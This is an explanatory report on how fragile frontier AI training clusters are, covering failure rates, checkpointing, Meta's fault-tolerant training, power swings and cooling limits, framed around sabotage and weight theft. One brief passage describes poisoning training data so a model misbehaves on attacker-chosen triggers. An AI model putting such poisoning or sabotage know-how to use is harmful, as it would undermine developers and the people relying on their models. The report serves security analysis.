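# How fragile AI training clusters are, and what that means for sabotage and theft

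## What is a frontier training cluster, and what could an attacker want from it?

A frontier training cluster is a very large group of specialized chips, plus the network, storage, power and cooling they need, that a company uses to train one of the most capable AI models of its day. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its predictions fit a huge body of examples. For the largest models this takes weeks or months of nearly continuous computation, which engineers call a training run. Only a few companies work at this scale, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

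An ordinary data center runs thousands of unrelated programs, so one dead server inconveniences only a few customers. The chips in a training cluster, by contrast, all work on a single calculation and wait for one another at every stage. Training runs often break down, but how easily an attacker could break one, and how much harm that would do, depend on what breaks, who can reach it, and how long the repair takes.

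### From chip to campus

The smallest unit is the accelerator, a chip that does the multiplications that make up most of AI training. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. A server holds a few accelerators along with ordinary processors and memory, and servers are stacked in a rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a description of its Fairwater sites, gives up to 72 GPUs and about 140 kilowatts per rack, and 1,360 kilowatts per row of racks. At those densities, a row holds nine or ten racks and some 700 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 chips fills roughly 1,400 racks. Longer cables slow the exchange of data between chips, so Microsoft put its racks on two floors to bring them closer together.

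Electricity usually arrives through a substation, which lowers the grid's voltage. Some sites, including SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, also draw on dedicated gas turbines. Most have diesel generators in case the main supply fails, but Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates the size of data centers, notes that backup at the largest AI sites increasingly falls short of peak demand. Microsoft left out on-site generation and battery backup for the GPUs at its newer Fairwater site because it considered the grid connection reliable enough and wanted to save money and time. Limited backup is easier to accept for training than for a service with customers waiting, since an interrupted training run can resume.

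Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Above about 100 kilowatts per rack, air can no longer remove it fast enough, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries it to chillers or large fans outside the building. A separate set of computers, the site's operational technology, controls the pumps, valves and electrical switches. It has little in common with the machines that run the model.

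The cluster's network has several layers. Very fast links connect the chips inside a rack. A backend network connects the racks and carries training traffic, while a frontend network handles job management and storage. Microsoft has added a long-distance optical network between sites because the largest jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility.

Storage feeds training data to the chips and keeps saved copies of the model. The data can be small. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the text used to train Meta's Llama 3 at over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 30 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of disks. Preparing such a dataset typically means processing more than a hundred times as much raw material. That partly explains why the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin,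 as Lockwood describes it on his personal website, has an entire building for storage and conventional processors next to the GPU building.

### How large the sites are

Companies rarely publish full specifications, so most public figures are estimates that Epoch AI makes from satellite images, permits and company filings. The rows below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) and, for Abilene, *AI data centers updates*. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a slightly older chip commonly used for comparison.

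| Site | Date of estimate | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | August 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | October 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | OpenAI |

For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order of the three is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives each estimate about an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 946 MW probably has a capacity between roughly 680 and 1,320 MW. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW in its general directory, and adds that average consumption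 at such sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By its count, the record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Computing capacity is very unevenly distributed among sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

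None of these numbers is the size of a training run. Colossus 2 grew in blocks, starting with a cluster of about 110,000 chips in October 2025 and adding a second of the same size by April 2026, and three companies now share the site. Other projects are spread over several sites. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, extends over three states and that most of its chips run finished models for users (inference). An attack on one campus might therefore disrupt several companies' work, only part of one training run, or no training at all.

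### What happens in one training step

A language model is a long chain of multiplications. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights, and they contain everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

At the start of a step, the cluster takes a batch of text and divides it among its replicas, groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model. Every replica predicts each next token in its share of the text and compares the predictions with what really follows. It then works out, for every weight, in which direction and how strongly a small change would reduce the error. That list of corrections is the gradient. The replicas add up their gradients over the network, take the average, and all make the same change:

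$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $g_i$ for the gradient from replica $i$, $N$ for the number of replicas, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the change. The next step begins with new text.

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, the replicas sum their gradients at every step, so none can start step $t+1$ until every gradient of step $t$ has arrived. Chips within a replica depend on each other even more closely, because a large model does not fit on one chip and the chips have to exchange intermediate results within each step. Duan and colleagues show that most of the traffic stays inside these small groups and only a small fraction crosses the whole cluster, but every chip has to wait for that fraction and sits idle if the job hangs.

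Developers protect against faults by saving checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which a run can restart. Besides the weights, a checkpoint holds running averages of past gradients and a more precise copy of the weights. Duan and colleagues give a checkpoint size of 980 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, or 14 bytes per weight. The weights alone, at the common two bytes each, would take about 140 gigabytes. When a run restarts, developers lose the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to find the fault and load the copy.

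### Three things an attacker may be after

The most obvious aim is to stop the work, which can mean very different things. An attacker may stop a training run, which can resume within an hour if the hardware is undamaged. An attacker may also disable a site, so that no run can use it until crews repair or replace equipment. Or a government may hope to delay another country's AI development, and even the loss of a whole site may not be enough to do that if the developer has others.

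An attacker who wants to corrupt the model needs the training run to continue. The goal is for the developer to finish with a model that is worse than it seems, or that misbehaves in circumstances the attacker chooses. The attacker may do this through the training data, the software or the hardware. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. If that holds at the frontier, a larger training set protects against poisoning less than one would expect.

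The third aim is to copy the model's weights or the developer's algorithmic secrets, which are the methods, code and findings that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes frontier weights as the product of hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor, stored in files terabytes in size. Unlike files that large, a good idea about training can fit in a sentence, so a person can memorize it or pass it on in conversation.

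These aims conflict. A thief who wants the weights needs the training run to succeed, so every breakdown is a setback. An attacker who wants to corrupt the model needs it to pass testing and reach users. Only an attacker who wants to stop the work can tolerate being noticed, and even that attacker may need to avoid being identified.

### Who might try

States have the widest choice of means and an interest in all three aims, whether to slow a rival or to catch up with one. IAPS names China and Russia as likely adversaries and expects both theft and sabotage. States can also use open force. Help Net Security reports that on March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Regional outages followed. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates but did not strike it. Help Net Security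 does not link the three damaged buildings to frontier training, so the episode shows only that data centers in general are exposed. Large campuses are also impossible to hide, and Epoch AI finds them in satellite images by their rows of fans and their substations.

We have to reason about criminals from their motive, which is money. By Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT capacity needs about $26 billion of servers and network equipment. If that equipment stays useful for five years (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), each idle day wastes about $14 million, which gives an extortionist leverage. Stolen weights look harder to turn into cash, because a buyer would need the chips to run them and would have to accept the risk of being caught with them. The weights also lose value with every new model release.

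Insiders are people with legitimate access: the developer's staff, the site operator's staff, and the many contractors who build and maintain the site. Their access lets them skip the hardest part of an intrusion. They may act for money, out of grievance or conviction, or for a state that has recruited or pressured them, so this category overlaps with all the others. Insiders probably have the most to gain from copying, because they can leave the building with ideas in their heads.

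Finally, activists might want publicity or a halt to construction, but secretly corrupting a model would achieve neither. Most opposition to data centers is lawful politics, though Help Net Security notes that a hostile state could amplify it.

It can be hard to tell these groups apart after an attack. IAPS reports that when an intruder breached OpenAI in 2023, the company judged that the person was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government, and chose not to notify the authorities. That judgment may well have been right, but the company made it itself, and the government's chance to investigate depended on it.

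### Fragility, vulnerability and consequence

In this report, fragility means how easily a training run breaks by itself, and vulnerability means how easily someone can break it on purpose. Consequence means how much is lost, and for how long.

Fragility and vulnerability are easy to confuse because the same part can fail by accident or by attack. But an attacker needs a password and a way past the fence, so a cluster can break several times a day and still be hard for an outsider to reach. Equipment that almost never fails by accident may also stand in plain view. Accidents are mostly scattered and unrelated, while a person can choose when to attack and come back after the repair. A record of ordinary breakdowns is therefore a good measure of fragility but a poor measure of the other two.

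A cluster can fail often without doing much harm to a training run. In an invented example, a run stops eight times a day. The cluster saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, so each stop loses five minutes of work on average, and restarting takes another ten. The run loses two hours a day, so sixty days of training take about sixty-five and a half. Training takes longer and costs more, but the resulting model is the same.

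Suppose a second site runs without interruption for years, until a fire destroys equipment that takes nine months to replace. If the developer kept a checkpoint elsewhere, the model survives and the run can continue on any spare chips, but the site's own capacity is still gone for nine months. At eight stops a day, each lasting fifteen minutes, the fragile cluster would break down more than 11,000 times in four years and lose about four months in total, less than half of what the robust site loses in one fire. The difference comes almost entirely from recovery time.

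## Why can one failed part stop a hundred thousand chips?

Synchronous training needs every replica's gradient at every step, so losing one group of chips interrupts all the others. *SPARe* (2026) proposes a way to make training on more than 100,000 chips more resilient to such losses.

The usual software makes it difficult for the other replicas to leave the missing gradient out, even though the average of eleven gradients is nearly as useful as the average of twelve. Since the chips of a replica share one copy of the model, one dead chip disables the whole replica. The library that moves data between chips, usually Nvidia's NCCL, also needs a complete list of participants when it starts. As a result, when one GPU fails, all of them go back to the last checkpoint and reopen their connections, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues,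 2026), a paper from Meta.

### How one slow chip holds up the rest

Chips often exchange data in a ring, each passing a piece to one neighbor and waiting for the next piece from the other. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monitoring system at ByteDance, traces a delay around a ring of four chips. At first only the slow chip is late. Then its neighbor waits for it, the next chip waits for that neighbor, and in the end all four finish together at the pace of the slowest. Every chip belongs to several such groups, some inside its replica and some across replicas, so the delay spreads from group to group and can reach the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

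The failed part is hard to find because all the chips stop almost at once. In one failure that Deng and colleagues describe, a GPU became defective and all the chips got stuck in communication, but no machine reported an error. The job sat idle for ten minutes until a timeout ended it, and engineers reproduced the fault only after more than six hours of test training on several machines. Mycroft, a tool ByteDance uses, records how far each data transfer has progressed. It detects such problems within 15 seconds in 90 percent of cases and identifies the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60 percent.

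Parts that slow down without failing are even harder to find, because they may produce no error. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a cluster-software company's analysis of a 504-GPU training cluster, describes operators who noticed slow servers only by comparing the speed of different sessions. Lablup also cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 percent of large jobs suffered from slow components and took 35 percent longer on average. In another study that Lablup cites, such delays wasted 10.4 percent of GPU hours, and the main causes were unevenly divided work and software pauses rather than bad hardware.

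### What a restart involves

After a failure, operators have to replace the faulty machine. At Meta, handing all the GPUs back to the scheduling system and requesting them again could take up to five minutes, so the company keeps a few machines on standby. Next the GPUs reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's own faster version of NCCL. Then they load the checkpoint and run health checks, which takes about the same time whatever the size of the cluster. The first training step can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and prepare data.

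Salpekar and colleagues put the total at up to 10 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. This figure is rough because they lacked the resources to repeat the largest tests, and some stages vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

Smaller clusters do not necessarily restart faster. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study from Alibaba and Harvard, reports an average restart time of 6.47 minutes for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs: about half a minute to stop and clean up, 1.5 minutes to reschedule, and 4.45 minutes to start the software and load the checkpoint. At Lablup's cluster, loading alone took 33 minutes on average, although the storage system delivered only about a fifth of its maximum read speed. The cluster had also run into a storage bottleneck that appeared at 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. Restart time evidently depends at least as much on engineering as on size.

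### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose that each GPU, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, interrupts the run once every $m$ hours on average, and that these interruptions are independent. The rates add up, so with $N$ GPUs the average time between interruptions is

$$M = \frac{m}{N}$$

Twice as many GPUs halve the time between failures.

The usual reference point is Llama 3, which Meta trained in 2024 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Lablup repeats Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is about 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption, or one per GPU roughly every 5.8 years. A cluster of 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. The count also includes software bugs, bad cables and unplanned maintenance, so 5.8 years is not a chip's lifespan. Despite the interruptions, Meta kept effective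 training time above 90 percent, and its staff had to intervene substantially only three times.

The formula assumes that servers fail independently. It still works when servers differ in quality, because unequal failure rates still add up, and operators can raise the average $m$ by removing the worst machines. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from training, though some of these exclusions were precautions, so they overstate the number of real defects. But if a shared cause such as a power dip or a bad software update hits a thousand servers at once, the formula no longer holds, and we can learn very little from the failure rate of a single server.

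Even without shared causes, $m$ varies widely between clusters. Lablup estimates 56.2 hours between abnormal endings on the 480 GPUs that were training, or about 27,000 GPU-hours, roughly half the Llama 3 figure. Operators ended some of those sessions themselves, so the hardware probably failed less often than this. Lao and colleagues cite a Meta figure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or only 8,100 GPU-hours. At these rates, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 16 minutes and every 5 minutes, respectively. A projection from one cluster to another is likely to be wrong by a factor of several.

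### Meta's record at 32,000 GPUs

The best recent evidence comes from a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and an effective training time of 95 to 97 percent. They attribute 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware. Their full count comes to 678:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% |
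| PCIe devices (components attached to a server's internal data links) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
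| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| All other causes | 20 | 3.0% |

Memory replaced faulty GPU computation at the top of this list. Faulty computation fell to fourth place after Meta fixed specific faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. PCIe problems went from negligible to second place, partly because of a shared cause, a firmware bug that switched drives into read-only mode. The 37 numerical errors, some of them silent data corruption (wrong results without any error signal), came from just seven servers, yet the investigations took between several hours and several days. Building equipment hardly appears, with only two interruptions from cooling, so the table is strong evidence about the reliability of servers but weak evidence about the site around them.

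For 100,000 GPUs, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. That is 2.8 times as many as the rate at 32,000 GPUs implies. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs make 12,500 servers, and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day come to about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the 18 minutes to estimates from their own studies in one passage and to production data in another, and do not explain the difference.

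The figures for 32,000 GPUs are at least consistent with one another. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the job would stop every 2.6 hours, and a loss of 3 to 5 percent would mean five to eight minutes per stop, which is a plausible restart time. The higher rate may be real, because a new and larger cluster spread over several buildings could well be less reliable per server. It may also come from older data. Lao and colleagues combine a 4.45-minute restart with failure rates that Meta had published earlier and project a loss of 16.47 percent at 64,000 GPUs. If that loss is the restart time divided by the time between failures, the earlier rate was one failure every 27 minutes, which scales to about 18 minutes at 98,000 GPUs. The match may be a coincidence, and the mention of production data is evidence against the older-data explanation. Still, 50 minutes seems the safer guess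 for a mature cluster and 18 minutes for a troubled or very new one.

### How much training time is left

Meta's estimate of effective training time subtracts the recovery time $R$ from the time between failures:

$$E = \frac{M - R}{M} = 1 - \frac{R}{M}$$

If recovery takes 10 minutes, a failure every 18 minutes leaves 44 percent of the time for training. That share rises to 67 percent with a failure every 30 minutes and 80 percent with one every 50 minutes. The argument that synchronous training breaks down at 100,000 GPUs therefore depends heavily on the 18-minute figure, which is unexplained.

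The formula also treats failures as evenly spaced. If they come at random, some happen while the run is already down and waste less time. The run then makes progress whenever the last failure was more than $R$ minutes ago. This is true for a fraction $e^{-R/M}$ of the time, or 57, 72 and 82 percent in the three cases. But neither formula includes the work that chips repeat after going back to a checkpoint.

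One extra stop makes little difference to a cluster that already stops 29 to 80 times a day. Lao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 GPUs at $1.44 million a day at Amazon's public prices. At that rate, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for ten minutes costs about $60,000. To delay the run, an attacker would have to cause repeated stops, or one that the usual recovery cannot fix.

### How often to save a checkpoint

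Saving a checkpoint takes time, and so does repeating lost work. If a run pauses for $\delta$ minutes at each save and saves every $T$ minutes, saving takes up a share $\delta/T$ of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further share $T/2M$. The sum of the two is smallest at

$$T_{\text{opt}} = \sqrt{2\,\delta\,M}$$

This is Young's approximation, from 1974. $\delta$ includes only the time that training is paused. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that a large system may take several minutes to write its checkpoint in the background but pause training for only seconds.

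For the main phase of training, Lablup estimates that each save pauses the run for 18 seconds (0.3 minutes) and that failures are 56.2 hours (3,372 minutes) apart. The formula then gives a best interval between saves of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3 \times 3372} \approx 45$ minutes. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes, so they lost 2.2 percent of the time instead of the 1.3 percent they would have lost at the best interval. Across 23 abnormal endings, the average loss was 0.98 hours of work, close to the half interval used in the formula.

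At the optimal save interval, the fraction of time lost to saving and repeated work is $\sqrt{2\delta/M}$, so it grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. If a run on 100,000 GPUs also paused for 18 seconds per save and failed every 18 minutes, it should save about every 3.3 minutes and would lose about 18 percent of its time this way, on top of the restarts. Most runs are far from those conditions. *Every Activation Boosted*, the 2025 report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same rule from the number of failures per day and gives 48 minutes as the interval used in training.

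The rule is only a guide. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) points out that it assumes constant failure rates and save times, and that it holds only if the time between failures is much longer than the time a save takes. The rule also assumes that operators notice faults immediately. If detection is slow, the best interval between saves is longer.

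### Keeping the other replicas running

Saving more often does not shorten the restart, so Meta restarts only the replica that failed. Salpekar and colleagues call this method FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism). More than 100,000 GPUs do not fit into one building, so Meta links several nearby buildings into a single network. Compared with a message inside a rack, a message takes about 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. The links between zones and between buildings also have less capacity than the GPUs could use. FT-HSDP suits this layout because Meta can keep each replica within one zone or building, and only the exchange of gradients, which tolerates delay better, has to cross between buildings.

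When a GPU fails, the surviving replicas wait up to 60 seconds for its gradient before they treat its replica as lost. A lead GPU in each surviving replica then checks whether all the others in that replica finished exchanging gradients. If they did, the replica updates its weights. Otherwise, it discards the unfinished gradients and repeats the step. The surviving replicas then continue with a smaller batch of data while the failed one finds a replacement GPU and restarts.

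In Meta's scheme, healthy replicas keep training while one that has fallen behind catches up. Normally they would have to wait. The returning replica copies the current weights and the rest of the training state from them while they work on the next step, and at the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. It has copied the weights the others started the step with and receives the same total gradient, so it ends with the same weights. From then on it trains normally.

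To make this work, Meta had to write its own program for exchanging gradients. In NCCL, the GPUs control the communication, and they are bad at complicated decisions such as which participants to drop after an error. In Meta's version, CPUs handle these decisions and the GPUs move the data, at about the same speed as NCCL. With smaller replicas, each failure removes less capacity, but every replica needs enough memory for the whole model, so Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas. Since a failed replica can copy its state from another, Meta writes checkpoints to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, and needs them only when the whole system restarts.

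### What Meta measured, and what it extrapolated

Salpekar and colleagues tested the method once, briefly, on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. The model had several trillion parameters. They shut down one replica on purpose, and the other eleven continued at the same speed per GPU as before. From the 10-minute recovery and a total stall of 3 minutes, they calculate an effective training time of 80 percent: in every 18 minutes, all replicas train for 8 minutes and eleven of them train for another 7. The same calculation gives these values at other failure rates:

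| Time between failures | All replicas restart (10-minute stall) | One replica restarts (3-minute stall) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Meta's estimate) | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3 rate) | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes (rate at 32,000 GPUs) | 80% | 93% |

The 3-minute figure looks optimistic. In the test, the shutdown stalled training for about three minutes and the replica's return stalled it for another 100 seconds, so the total was closer to four and a half minutes. Half of the first stall had two avoidable causes, a software bug and a mechanism that smooths out sudden changes in power use. Meta says it has solved both problems, which would bring the total down to about 3 minutes, but it had not repeated the test. With the stalls as measured, effective training time at one failure every 18 minutes would be a little over 70 percent, still far better than 44 percent.

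The evidence on whether the interruptions harm the model comes from much smaller experiments. Meta used 256 GPUs to train models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, and repeatedly removed up to three replicas at once, in some cases for thousands of steps. The training error fluctuated but returned to that of an undisturbed run, and scores on coding, reasoning, math and general text showed no clear difference. But the full-scale test used nearly 400 times as many GPUs and a different type of model. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating from the small experiments is questionable, and point out that hardly anyone can afford to compare several runs at full scale.

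Alibaba's approach is to replace the broken machine faster. In Lao and colleagues' system, a standby machine runs its slow first training step in advance, using recorded data in place of messages from other machines. When it takes over, only its own connections have to change. At 1,024 GPUs, the interruption lasted about 20 seconds. But the experiments assume that operators locate the fault instantly, whereas Meta's system spends a minute just waiting for the missing gradient. Lao and colleagues project that the method would cut wasted GPU time by 55 percent at 64,000 GPUs.

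These results are hard to compare because, according to *FailBench* (2026), a test suite for such methods, no earlier published study measured the methods on the same cluster with the same failures. *FailBench* does, but on only eight GPUs. A test of that size can show which designs halt when a part fails, but not how much time they would lose on a frontier cluster.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that checkpoints held in GPU memory would allow training on millions of GPUs. Meta's measurements only partly support this. Reconnecting, not loading the checkpoint, was the stage that took longer as the cluster grew, and faster checkpoints don't shorten it. Replicas do help, because only the failed one has to rebuild its internal connections. Google does something similar; Salpekar and colleagues quote its statement that Gemini training continues with fewer chips after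 a local failure.

Replicas protect a run best when failures stay small. If Meta spread its 12 replicas evenly over the four buildings, losing one building would remove three replicas, a quarter of the computing capacity. The small experiments suggest training could continue, but at full scale Meta removed only one replica. An outage across all four buildings would stop every replica, even if each could recover on its own.

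## What happens when a cluster runs close to its power and cooling limits?

Buildings on a campus often share a grid connection, so a brief voltage dip can stop every replica at once. The campus can also disturb the grid, because a hundred thousand chips speeding up and slowing down together cause swings in demand that are very difficult for a power company to handle.

### Why a site's power draw rises and falls as one

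For most of a training step, the chips calculate at close to their maximum power. Then they exchange gradients, and many of them have little to do until the exchange ends, so their power draw falls. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on smoothing these swings, puts the drop at about 80 percent for an H100, within milliseconds. It estimates that 50,000 H100s draw about 35 MW while they calculate and 7 MW while they communicate.

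Most electricity customers don't behave like this. In a heat wave, all the air conditioners in a city run more, but each compressor switches on and off at its own moment, so the ups and downs largely cancel out. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, call this load diversity and describe it as the assumption on which grid operators have relied for a century. If $N$ devices each fluctuate by a typical amount $\sigma$, their total fluctuates by

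$$\sqrt{N}\,\sigma \ \text{ if they are independent, and } \ N\sigma \ \text{ if they move in step.}$$

For 100,000 chips, moving in step makes the fluctuation 316 times as large.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, has the best measurements, including a power recording from a large training job on H100 racks. Power can drop at least once a second in some jobs and only once every few tens of seconds in others. In a version of that recording that the Stanford group used, the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart, close to the 20 seconds that a normal training step takes on Meta's largest cluster. Checkpoints, restarts and the start and end of a job also change the power draw, but less regularly.

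Crashes cause the most abrupt changes in power draw. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a 40 MW cluster whose power fell at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault. A large gas turbine of the kind used to balance the grid can change its output by about 0.5 MW per second. The cluster could therefore shed 32 MW in a fifth of a second, while the turbine would need about a minute to follow. The researchers derived the cluster's power curve from an H100 training job, so it may involve some scaling. Companies rarely publish power recordings of whole clusters, and much of the research relies on a few such recordings.

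The largest clusters stop dozens of times a day, so such drops are routine. Restarting only the failed replica doesn't entirely prevent them, because the other replicas still pause briefly.

### How a swinging load can shake a grid

Supply and demand on a grid must always match. When demand suddenly falls, generators receive more energy than they can deliver, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz). When demand jumps, they slow down. The momentum of the spinning machines limits these changes at first, but according to NVIDIA, power plants may need one to 90 minutes to adjust fully to a sudden increase in demand.

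A repeated power swing can do more harm than a single one of the same size, because a grid has natural frequencies at which its parts tend to oscillate against each other, and small pushes that match those frequencies add up. Groups of generators at opposite ends of long transmission lines oscillate slowly, neighboring power plants somewhat faster, and the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth faster still. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in their recording was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, which is close to some of these natural frequencies.

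In January 2019, an unstable unit at a Florida power plant caused a far-reaching oscillation of this kind. Its output swung by about 200 MW until operators disconnected it. Choukse and colleagues say that this caused no serious disruption but point out that a large training job could swing by much more. *EasyRider* seems to describe the same event, but it attributes the oscillation to a load and says that generators hundreds of miles away were damaged. The account by Choukse and colleagues seems safer to rely on because it is more specific about the source.

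Most of the evidence on how AI data centers affect whole grids comes from simulations. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, added 1,000 MW data centers to two standard grid models. One is a simplified western North American grid with 179 connection points and 60.8 GW of demand, and the other is a northeastern grid with 140 connection points and 27.7 GW. They modeled the data centers' power draw from published measurements, with a main cycle of roughly one second.

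| Simulated case | Data centers' share of demand | Largest frequency swing, peak to peak |
|---|---|---|
| Western model, seven data centers | 11.5% | about 0.2 Hz |
| Same, with half the generator inertia | 11.5% | over 0.4 Hz |
| Half the inertia and data centers three times as large | 34.5% | about 0.5 Hz |
| Northeastern model, three data centers | 10.8% | about 0.1 Hz |

The US grid normally stays between 59.9 and 60.1 Hz, so even the first case would cover that whole range. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources cut inertia the most, yet the oscillation became smaller because the change also removed a natural frequency that matched the load's. Spreading the data centers across the grid made the oscillation worse than clustering them did, although clustering caused low voltage.

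These numbers are too uncertain to treat as forecasts. The simulated swings are probably too large because both grid models had unstable natural oscillations before Ko and Zhu added any fluctuating load. Choukse and colleagues cite a study of real North American grids in which most of the dominant oscillations died down quickly. But only a fifth of each data center's load fluctuated in the simulations, and a site that runs a single training job could fluctuate much more. Ko and Zhu also cite monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations on real grids.

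*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026), a second simulation study, used three other test systems. In its simulations, a large enough repeated swing in power draw could destabilize a weak grid that recovers easily from small disturbances. Two nearby sites that swung together roughly doubled the voltage oscillation, while two that swung in alternation almost canceled each other out. Companies that train on several campuses at once may therefore have to coordinate their timing with the grid operator, or at least keep the campuses from swinging together.

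### How little time a cooling failure leaves

According to *EasyRider*, a rack of ordinary processors has traditionally drawn around 30 kilowatts at peak, a rack of AI chips now draws over 100, and new industry designs allow for up to a megawatt. The liquid that cools such racks has to keep moving, because only a small amount touches the chips at any moment.

If cooling stops, the temperature rises at a rate of

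$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{P}{m\,c}$$

where $P$ is the heat produced, $m$ the mass that absorbs it, and $c$ the heat needed to warm one kilogram of that material by one degree Celsius. Suppose that 100 kilograms of water circulate through one of Microsoft's 140-kilowatt racks. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water warms by a third of a degree per second, or 20 degrees in a minute. If the pumps stop as well, only the chip and its metal plate absorb the heat. A one-kilowatt chip on half a kilogram of copper would warm by about five degrees per second, which means 20 degrees in four seconds.

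The masses in this example are assumptions. A site with large water tanks has much more time after a chiller failure, but the tanks don't help if the liquid stops flowing. Nobody can react within four seconds, so the chips have to slow down or switch off automatically. When that protection works, a cooling failure interrupts the run without destroying the hardware.

Cooling failures caused few of the interruptions Meta recorded, but a single one can affect many chips. A faulty GPU disables one replica, while a failed pump or a wrong command from the site's control system could overheat a whole row or hall.

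Cooling also depends on electricity, and the batteries that back up the chips don't necessarily power the pumps and fans. Krajacic and colleagues model a data center in which the cooling motors connect directly to the grid, while the computing equipment draws power through a battery system. At such a site, a power cut would leave the chips running without cooling, so the batteries would gain the operator very little time.

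### Why data centers disconnect themselves

Lightning or a fallen branch can cause a short circuit on a transmission line. Protective switches usually isolate the line within a fraction of a second, but until they do, the voltage dips over a wide area. Many data centers respond by switching to batteries and diesel generators. A site has good ride-through if it can stay connected during such a dip.

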